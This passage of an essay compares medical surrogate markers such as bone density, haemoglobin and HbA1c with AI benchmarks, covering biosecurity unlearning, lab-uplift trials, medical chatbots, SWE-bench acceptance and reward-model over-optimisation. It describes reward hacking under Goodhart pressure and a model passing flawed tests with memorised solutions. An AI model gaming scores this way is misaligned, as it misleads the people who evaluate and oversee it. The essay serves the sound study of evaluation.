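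The 33-point fall in WMDP score after unlearning may still reflect a useful reduction in risk when people use the model through a company's website, because most of them can't alter it and those who ask casually will get worse answers. The score is most misleading for models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone can then modify them, so the same fall could reflect very little reduction in risk.

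The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtered models scored near chance on the relevant WMDP questions and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to restore the missing ability through further training, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of it as models protected by existing methods applied after training.

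Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, with no significant loss on other tasks. Filters miss some harmful documents and remove some harmless ones, and a more capable model may use related science to work out part of what is missing. Nobody has shown that results from models of 6.9 billion parameters hold for the largest models.

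As in the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers can compare models that differ only in their training. A filtered model is loosely like someone born with a low level of Lp(a), a harmful particle, and an unlearned model is like a patient who starts treatment at 60. Late treatment disappoints for different reasons, since arteries accumulate damage while a model retains information, but in both cases it would be a mistake to infer the effect of removing something late from the effect of never having had it.

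Even filtering addresses only one cause of danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, which could happen if the model had web search. If a user already has the right documents, the model's general ability to read and explain them may matter more than any hazardous facts it learned in training, and filtering is designed to preserve that ability.

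## Markers that capture only part of what the outcome requires

Someone who wants to do harm with an AI model's help needs more than hazardous knowledge. They may also need materials, equipment, practical skill and the patience to repeat a failed step. A test of what the model knows covers only the knowledge. Some medical markers also capture only part of what an outcome requires, and they can mislead even when they are among its causes.

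Suppose that a laboratory procedure works only if a novice has correct instructions, picks the right materials and handles them properly. The chance of success is then a product, in which each chance assumes that the earlier parts went right:

**chance of success = chance of correct instructions × chance of right materials × chance of proper handling**

If the novice picks the right materials half the time and handles them properly one time in ten, a language model that raises the chance of correct instructions from 40% to 90% raises the chance of success from 2% to 4.5%. For a trained technician who gets each of those other two parts right 90% of the time, the same model raises it from about 32% to 73%. The slope in the earlier equation is the product of the parts that the marker leaves out, which is 0.05 for the novice and 0.81 for the technician. A test of the model's instructions would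 give the same score for both.

An intervention can also affect the requirements that nobody measures. If novices trusted the model so much that they became careless and handled the materials properly only 4% of the time, their chance of success would be 1.8%, slightly lower than without the model. Sodium fluoride seems to have had a similar effect on bone, raising its density while weakening it in ways that density doesn't measure.

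### Sodium fluoride and fractures

In osteoporosis, bones lose mineral and structure until they break under ordinary loads. Doctors measure bone mineral density with a scan, and people with low density break more bones. Sodium fluoride raises density, especially in the spine, and in 1990 it was the only drug known to make the body form new bone, so it was natural to expect it to reduce fractures.

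However, almost no well-controlled study had counted fractures, according to *Fluoride and Bone*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Lindsay, 1990). In the early 1980s, the US National Institutes of Health asked researchers to propose trials that would count fractures. In one of the trials that followed, published in 1990, Riggs and colleagues randomly assigned 202 postmenopausal women who already had vertebral fractures to take 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. All the women also took calcium.

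| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Density of the lower spine | 35% higher on fluoride than on placebo |
| Density of the neck of the thigh bone | 12% higher |
| Density of the upper thigh bone at the trochanter | 10% higher |
| Density of the forearm shaft | 4% lower |
| New vertebral fractures | 163 on fluoride, 136 on placebo (not a significant difference) |
| New fractures elsewhere | 72 on fluoride, 24 on placebo |

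Fluoride increased bone density most in the spine, but it did not reduce spinal fractures, and fractures elsewhere tripled. If bone density had been the main measure, fluoride would have looked highly effective.

Other researchers disputed the tripling. Most of the extra fractures were incomplete, cracks that did not go through the bone. *A Randomized Trial of Sodium Fluoride as a Treatment for Postmenopausal Osteoporosis* (Kleerekoper, Peterson and colleagues, 1991) describes a parallel trial in 84 women. Bone scans of the legs showed similar spots, but none progressed to a complete fracture. Kleerekoper and colleagues saw no biological reason to add complete and incomplete fractures together, and said that neither trial had found a difference in complete ones. Lindsay reported that the risk of complete fractures in the larger trial was twice as high on fluoride. Both statements can be true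 if there were too few complete fractures for the doubling to be statistically significant.

Nobody disputed that fluoride had failed to prevent vertebral fractures. In the smaller trial, 74% of the women on fluoride and 67% of those on placebo had a new one, again not a significant difference. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* later pooled 11 trials with 1,429 participants. After four years, fluoride had raised bone density in the spine by 16%, and the risk of a vertebral fracture was 0.90 times that in the comparison groups (confidence interval 0.71 to 1.14). The risk of other fractures was 1.85 times as high, though that figure probably includes the disputed counts.

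Earlier studies without a proper comparison group had reported large reductions in vertebral fractures. Kleerekoper and colleagues attributed the difference to the missing controls. So for years, doctors saw the marker improve and had what looked like evidence that the outcome was improving too.

### Why denser bone can be weaker

A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains. *Interest of Bone Histomorphometry in Bone Pathophysiology Investigation* lists other factors that affect bone strength: the microscopic architecture, the composition of the collagen and mineral, and the build-up of tiny cracks. Fluoride increased the amount of mineral but probably worsened at least two of these other factors.

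Fluoride enters the crystals that make bone hard and changes their size and structure. The new bone is also partly woven, with disorganised fibres like those of immature bone, and much of it is incompletely mineralised. A separate problem is that the spongy bone inside a vertebra is a lattice of thin struts, and osteoporosis breaks some of the connections between them. A strut that is no longer attached at one end bears little load, even if it is thickened, and Lindsay doubted whether any treatment that added bone to a lattice already broken in this way could restore its strength.

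Bone density fell in the shaft of the forearm, which suggests another harm. The shaft of a long bone is mostly cortical bone, the dense outer layer, and a doctor who scanned only the spine would have missed the loss there.

Mechanical tests that break the bone provide more direct evidence. In *Marked decrease in trabecular bone quality after five years of sodium fluoride*, Sogaard, Mosekilde and colleagues (1994) tested samples from patients' hip bones and reported that the quality of the spongy bone had fallen markedly after five years of treatment.

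In the equation, this loss of bone quality is an off-pathway effect. It is harder to avoid than torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure, which later CETP inhibitors largely lacked, because the new bone that raised the density reading with fluoride was itself faulty.

Fluoride's effect on fractures may depend on the dose, however. In *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994) reanalysed the trial's data, grouping the women's years of observation by spinal density. Vertebral fractures fell to 24 per 100 person-years as density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimetre, then rose to 52 at 1.6. Higher density was still associated with fewer fractures unless it had risen quickly or blood fluoride had risen a lot. Two women with the same density could therefore face different risks, depending on how each had reached it.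 These comparisons were not randomised, but they led Riggs and colleagues to suggest that lower doses might reduce vertebral fractures moderately.

*Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis* reports that a slow-release form did much better, raising density less but reducing spinal fractures by 70% to 80%. Larger trials might have settled whether that was right, but *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* found no new randomised trials of fluoride and fractures after 2003, perhaps because many guidelines had stopped recommending the treatment. Whether low doses prevent fractures is unresolved, although the evidence against high doses is strong.

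### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology benchmarks measure whether a model can answer questions, but producing a virus also takes manual skill, equipment and judgement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

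Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy as a safe substitute. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they chose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

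Leading models were already outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their results on such tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ProtocolQA. Readers might have expected from those scores that the models would greatly increase what a novice could do.

Only 4 of 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). In cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The language-model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

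The main comparison is very imprecise by itself because there were only nine successes in total. The language models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is above 1, even though the internet group had one more success, because it also uses results from tasks where the language models' users did better. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, the interval would mean a success rate between about 5% and 16%.

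The trial was too small because the work proved harder than expected. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the other group would finish the core sequence, and both predictions were far too high. But the predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, is just inside the interval of 0.69 to 2.35. So the trial is much better evidence that novices rarely finish such work than that language models hardly help them.

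Records of how people used the models suggest which parts were missing. Participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. In molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and the models were often wrong. People with models requested materials sooner than people without them, but both groups asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense if sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. Four in ten people with models never uploaded an image, and heavier use did not predict success at cell culture.

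Task completion is a coarse measure because it misses partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the language-model group than of the comparison group got that far. The models may have helped many people get further without finishing. If so, a longer trial might have found a larger difference.

The result also covers only novices using models from mid-2025. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas a trained biologist often would. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that hindered participants in the cloning task. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

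### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recorded many more successes and failures in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Their trial produced the fall from 95% to 34% described earlier, and its design shows where accuracy was lost.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on what each patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

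The models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 66% to 73% when talking with a participant. Participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. About half of the models' correct suggestions did not appear in the participant's final answer. A model suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants chose among them only slightly better than chance, since 39% of the conditions they listed were correct.

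The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, which implies that a little under half of that group succeeded. The two groups did about equally well on the more practical decision of where to seek care, at around 43%. The models alone scored only 56% on that decision, so the benchmark-style figure of 95% came from the easier and less consequential question.

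Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the failures. They gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Tests with language models playing the patients did not predict the failures either. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions 61% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people.

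The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to. The conditions were also common, and the models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher when tested alone, but it is unclear how much that would help a user who leaves out the key symptom or ignores the right suggestion. A model that asked better questions could get the user to mention the symptom.

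Professional knowledge does not seem to be enough for people using an AI to match what the AI does alone. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the people it assisted.

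### Task assumptions and outcome assumptions

Raman and colleagues use Bean's trial to distinguish two kinds of assumption that connect a benchmark to real use. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that patients describe their symptoms as fully as a doctor would, or that they ask one question and stop. Researchers can test these assumptions by comparing real conversations with the benchmark's prompts and responses. If they differ, researchers can narrow the gap by improving the benchmark.

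Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the conversation, such as whether people follow correct advice and whether what is being scored tracks their health. No collection of conversations can settle these, because conversations don't record what people do next. Raman and colleagues attribute 31 of the points of accuracy lost in Bean's trial to task assumptions and 30 to outcome assumptions, so even a perfect imitation of patients' conversations would have predicted nearly double the real accuracy.

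One example of a failed outcome assumption comes from Abaluck and colleagues, who studied health workers testing patients for conditions such as malaria. Advice from a language model led the workers to rethink their tests and diagnoses, and they preferred the notes written with its help. But their approval was only a surrogate, and they did not become better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

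Raman and colleagues want benchmark designers to publish a card listing such assumptions, so that a hospital can check which ones hold for its own patients. The hospital would then see a gap before deployment, but not how large the gap is.

The same division helps in interpreting the laboratory trial. The Virology Capabilities Test uses questions that experts wrote in technical language. One task assumption is that novices ask similar questions, which researchers could check in the trial's chat logs. That novices can then keep cells alive is an outcome assumption, and testing it requires laboratory work.

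### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software seems less exposed to this problem than medicine because tests check a program directly, and it either passes or fails. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to open-source software projects. A model writes a code change, called a patch, and an automated grader runs tests on it. A score of 60% appears to mean that the model can fix 60% of such problems.

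In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the change. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measured the difference between passing the benchmark and being accepted. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

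The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their predecessors, about good code. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The acceptance rate was 35 points below the automated score before this adjustment and about 24 points below it afterward. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

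Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real faults. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Such a fix might satisfy a user at first but create extra work for the project for years.

Comparing successive models is closer to a drug trial. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the share that maintainers would accept barely changed. Opus 4 solved many problems that the older model had failed outright, but its solutions were poorly written. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, added only three passes and mainly improved the quality of the code. The score therefore rose more for the less useful of the two improvements, though these numbers are small.

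METR also found that acceptance was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but it considers this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

The evidence for the level gap is stronger, but it does not show that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they would usually run, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. Acceptance is also a judgement about code and does not measure whether the software served anyone better. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

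This case fits Raman and colleagues' division less neatly than the medical case does. Acceptance is an outcome, which the benchmark did not record, but everything the maintainers objected to was in the patch itself. Leaving aside faults in the benchmark's tests, a grader that also checked style and side effects could catch much of what the benchmark missed. A grader could not do the same in the medical case, where a patient may read the right diagnosis and ignore it.

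### When a partial score gives false reassurance

In the laboratory trial, the benchmark scores suggested more danger than the novices' results did, which is a false alarm if the modest estimate is right. In the other two comparisons, the scores overstated a benefit. When an outcome requires several things, a test of only one of them tends to exaggerate the outcome, so the direction of the error depends on whether that outcome is harm or protection.

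We should most expect false reassurance from safety scores. A high refusal rate is only one part of preventing misuse, because people may still rephrase a request, spread it over a long conversation or retrain a model whose weights are public. Fluoride treatment is a close parallel, since strong bone requires several things and the scan measured only density.

Overstating a benefit can also give false reassurance about safety. If a company cited 95% accuracy as proof that its health chatbot was safe, it would be ignoring that people using these models recognised fewer serious conditions than people without them.

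Capability scores can be falsely reassuring when a model can help with part of what the outcome requires but the test doesn't measure that part. Suppose a new model answers no more multiple-choice biology questions correctly than the last one but is much better at working out from a photograph why an experiment failed. It would be more useful to a novice, but its score would be the same.

The other parts can also become easier to obtain. In the invented example, the novice with the model succeeds only 4.5% of the time because proper handling is rare. If automated equipment raised the chance of proper handling from 10% to 90%, success would rise to about 40% with no change in the model or its score. Hong and colleagues list developments whose effects their trial cannot assess, including friendlier interfaces and tools that automate laboratory work. Trained researchers already have the practical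 skill, so a regulator who discounted every biology score because novices did poorly could badly underestimate the risk from experts.

Some harmful uses also have lower requirements than legitimate ones. A maintainer rejects code that works but is hard to read, while someone writing malicious software may need it to work only once and can try again after each failure. Subtracting METR's 24 points from a score on a hacking test would penalize the model for lacking qualities an attacker doesn't need.

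## Relations that break down when the marker is pushed hard

In the fluoride trial, vertebral fractures became less common as spinal density rose, then more common as it rose further. A marker that predicts the outcome well when it changes a little can predict it poorly when it changes a lot. The equation used so far leaves this out because it gives every unit of the marker the same value and treats the off-pathway effect as a fixed amount.

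Suppose a drug raises haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, in patients who have too little. The first extra gram per decilitre lowers their risk of death by 3 percentage points, the second by 2, the third by 1 and the fourth not at all. But each gram takes another dose, and each dose raises the risk of death by 1.5 points in some other way. Patients who gain two grams lower their overall risk by 2 points. Patients who gain four grams are back at their original risk, so a trial comparing the two groups would find that the patients with higher haemoglobin died more often.

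Studies of untreated people would not reveal the danger of using a drug to raise haemoglobin to a high target. Few untreated people have haemoglobin that high, and those who do reached it without the drug, so their risk doesn't include any harm from the doses. Patients treated to a target are exposed to that harm. Their doctors keep raising the dose until the marker reaches the target, so the patients whose markers respond least receive the most drug.

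### Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts bone marrow to produce red blood cells. The drugs epoetin and darbepoetin have the same effect as the hormone. Kidney patients with more red blood cells tend to live longer, so raising every patient's haemoglobin to a healthy person's level seemed reasonable.

Four trials tested this. In the table, the result of the Normal Hematocrit Trial comes from *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease*, and the other three come from *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13*.

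| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit | 1,233 on haemodialysis, at high cardiovascular risk | Normal haemoglobin against a lower level | No reduction in risk, but better quality of life |
| CHOIR | 1,432 not on dialysis | Target of 13.5 g/dL against 11.3 | Hazard ratio 1.34 (1.03–1.74) for death, heart attack, stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure |
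| CREATE | 603 not on dialysis | Target of 13–15 g/dL against 10.5–11.5 | No reduction in cardiovascular events |
| TREAT | 4,038 with diabetes and kidney disease | Darbepoetin, aiming for about 13 g/dL, against placebo | Hazard ratio 1.05 (0.94–1.17) for death or a cardiovascular event, and 1.92 (1.38–2.68) for stroke |

The CHOIR investigators hoped to show a 25% reduction in events over about three years, according to *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*. After a median follow-up of only 16 months, the group with the higher hemoglobin target had about a third more events. Some researchers doubted the result. *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* notes that this group began the trial with more past hypertension, more bypass surgery and more severe heart failure.

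TREAT was almost three times as large, and patients on placebo received darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL. The trial found no overall difference in deaths and cardiovascular events, but strokes nearly doubled in the darbepoetin group. After these trials, UK guidelines lowered the target to between 10 and 12 g/dL.

Nobody can tell from the trials whether the high haemoglobin or the large doses did the harm. More red cells make blood thicker, which might promote clots, but the drugs might also damage patients in ways unrelated to haemoglobin. Patients with the higher target got both higher haemoglobin and more of the drug, much as everyone on torcetrapib got both CETP inhibition and the drug's other effects. Comparing patients by dose doesn't separate the two effects either, because doctors give the largest doses to patients who respond poorly, and those patients are often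 the sickest.

Capping the dose can separate the effect of a higher haemoglobin target from the effect of a higher drug dose. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* used the records of 8,628 UK patients to imitate a trial in which nobody could take more than 150 micrograms of darbepoetin a week. Compared with a target of 9.5 to 11.5 g/dL, the hazard ratio for death was 0.92 (0.75 to 1.12) for a target of 10.5 to 12.5 and 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54) for 12.5 to 14.5.

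The first figure is mildly reassuring about a modest rise at a limited dose. The second is compatible with either no harm or harm as large as CHOIR's, so we can't tell from it whether capping the dose makes a high target safe. The study also excluded patients with marked resistance to the drug, who would have needed the largest doses.

### Glucose targets in ACCORD

The ACCORD trial tested whether bringing blood sugar close to normal would prevent heart attacks and strokes in people with type 2 diabetes. Its marker was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports the results for 10,251 patients. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in the intensive group and reached 6.4%. In the standard group they aimed for 7.0% to 7.9% and reached 7.5%.

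The investigators planned to follow patients for 5.6 years but stopped intensive treatment after about three and a half. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that 257 patients in the intensive group had died by then, compared with 203 in the standard group. The groups were about the same size, so the death rates were roughly 5% and 4%.

Hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls dangerously low, was the obvious possible explanation for the extra deaths. Severe episodes affected 16.2% of the intensive group and 5.1% of the standard group. But *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* cites a later analysis which found that, among patients who had a severe episode, those on standard treatment died at a higher yearly rate than those on intensive treatment. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because patients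 who have a severe episode even on standard treatment may be frailer to begin with.

An HbA1c of 6.4% does not seem to be deadly in itself. In ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 patients, intensive treatment reached the same level, and deaths were 7% lower than in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the ADVANCE patients started at a median of 7.2%, while those in ACCORD started at 8.1% and had to lower their HbA1c much further. The two trials suggest that how patients reach an HbA1c level can matter as much as the level itself.

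ACCORD's excess deaths were also concentrated in intensively treated patients whose glucose stayed high, not in those who came close to the target. This counts against the idea that low average glucose caused them. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that an HbA1c above 8.5% at the start of the trial predicted death independently of other factors.

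Doctors may have kept adding drugs for patients whose glucose stayed high, and those drugs may have done the harm. Alternatively, whatever made these patients' glucose hard to lower may also have made them more likely to die. We can't use the randomisation to choose between these explanations, because patients weren't randomly assigned to have glucose that stayed high. Nor can we conclude that intensive treatment is safe for people who respond to it. In CAST, patients whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress lived longer than those whose heartbeats were hard to suppress, even though the drugs were killing people.

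### Optimising against a learned reward

AI developers also push a measurement towards a target. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict those preferences. They can then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged but generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score.

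The score is a surrogate for the quality of the answers. If developers push it too far, it keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from it. They could then select answers using a small model's score and check the true reward for every value of n.

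One of their test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the small model scored much higher (0.90 against 0.23) and the large one much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). Single questions are erratic, and on this one the true reward recovered at very large n. Averaged over many questions, the results followed a smooth curve:

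**true reward = d(α − βd)**

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

**d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n**

With one answer there is no selection, so d is 0. The true reward is αd − βd², where α is how fast it rises at first and β is how strongly further selection erodes the gain. The slope of this curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the reward peaks at α²/(4β). The whole gain has disappeared by d = α/β, twice the distance to the peak.

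With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and reward measured in standard deviations of the true score, the reward peaks at d = 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2, where it equals 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. A distance of 2 means a divergence of 2² = 4, which takes about 147 answers to reach.

| Answers sampled | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
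| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, most of the gain comes from the first ten answers, and the decline after the peak is slow. Someone who tested up to 1,000 answers might not notice the decline. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues explain the two constants differently. Part of any high score is luck, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score, which lowers α. But if the luck follows a bell curve and is independent of quality, it never makes the true reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores even when the extra length makes them worse. This is the same mistake as assuming that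 a relation seen at haemoglobin levels between 9 and 11 also holds at 13.5.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their scores could withstand more optimisation. Training the language model by reinforcement learning also caused over-optimisation, but along a slightly different curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

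The haemoglobin and glucose trials are only partly comparable to best-of-n sampling. In both settings, pushing the marker moderately may help while pushing it hard does harm. But a patient with a measured haemoglobin of 13.5 really has that level, and the harm comes from the level or from the drug. In best-of-n sampling, a high score may simply be wrong, and selecting an answer does not change it. A closer medical comparison would be a company that tests thousands of compounds in small studies and develops the one that moves the marker most. The more compounds it tests, the more likely it is that the winner was selected because of a chance result.

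### When errors in the score take over

The damage done by pushing a score hard depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a reward model scores almost every answer correctly but gives one answer in 1,000 a huge bonus of random size, unrelated to quality. Among 10 answers, the chance that any has the bonus is about 1%, so picking the highest score nearly always finds the best answer. Among 5,000, the chance is over 99%, and the winner is usually the answer with the largest bonus. Its quality is about average, so generating 5,000 answers is little better than generating one.

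Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this breakdown. They treated the score as true quality plus an error, and studied what happens to average quality when only answers above a threshold are accepted and the threshold keeps rising. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability shrinks slowly as the error gets larger, average quality returns to where it started. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

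They also showed that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalise a model during training for moving too far from its starting point, measured by the same divergence as in Gao's curve. If the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, a model can barely move and still get an arbitrarily high score by very rarely producing an answer whose score is far too high. Its answers are no better overall than before. They proved that such a model exists but did not prove that training would find it.

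Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. So heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward signals may differ, and that real errors probably depend on quality.

Later work has shown that this dependence matters a great deal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers whose scores both follow bell curves. Right answers score higher on average, but if the scores of wrong answers vary more, the highest score in a large enough sample will belong to a wrong answer. They estimate the crossover at

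**n = exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]**

If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and the standard deviations differ by 0.3, the crossover is at about 260 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2, it is at about 270,000. A small change in spread that a developer could easily miss therefore determines whether the problem appears in ordinary use or practically never.

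The problem seems to be uncommon at the sample sizes researchers have tested. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for declines on real questions in several subjects, using learned reward models and 32 answers per question. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems with up to 256 answers, they found no clear decline when the reward models were given both the question and the answer. When one model was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was about 6 percentage points lower at 256.

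Gui and colleagues stress that a curve that rises throughout a test doesn't show what would happen with larger samples. Doctors face the same limit when they have tested a drug at only one dose. An imperfect score also doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score, which makes all its scores wrong but still ranks the answers perfectly.

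More preference data raises the peak true reward, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for human judgement, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. The "true" reward in both experiments is a model's score, so neither measures the gap between what people prefer and what is good for them.

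### Public benchmarks as targets

Benchmarks come under similar pressure even if nobody deliberately trains on them. Developers compare many versions of a model and tend to keep those with higher scores. The problems are also public, so they and their solutions can end up in training data.

METR's reviewers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting the score. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one.

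They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

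The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the problems that were hardest for its model. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. But a model that scores 80.9% has only about 95 problems left to solve. If most of the flawed problems are among those 95, raising the score further depends largely on passing faulty tests.

A model can pass a faulty test if it was trained on the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of these problems, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from a later version of the software.

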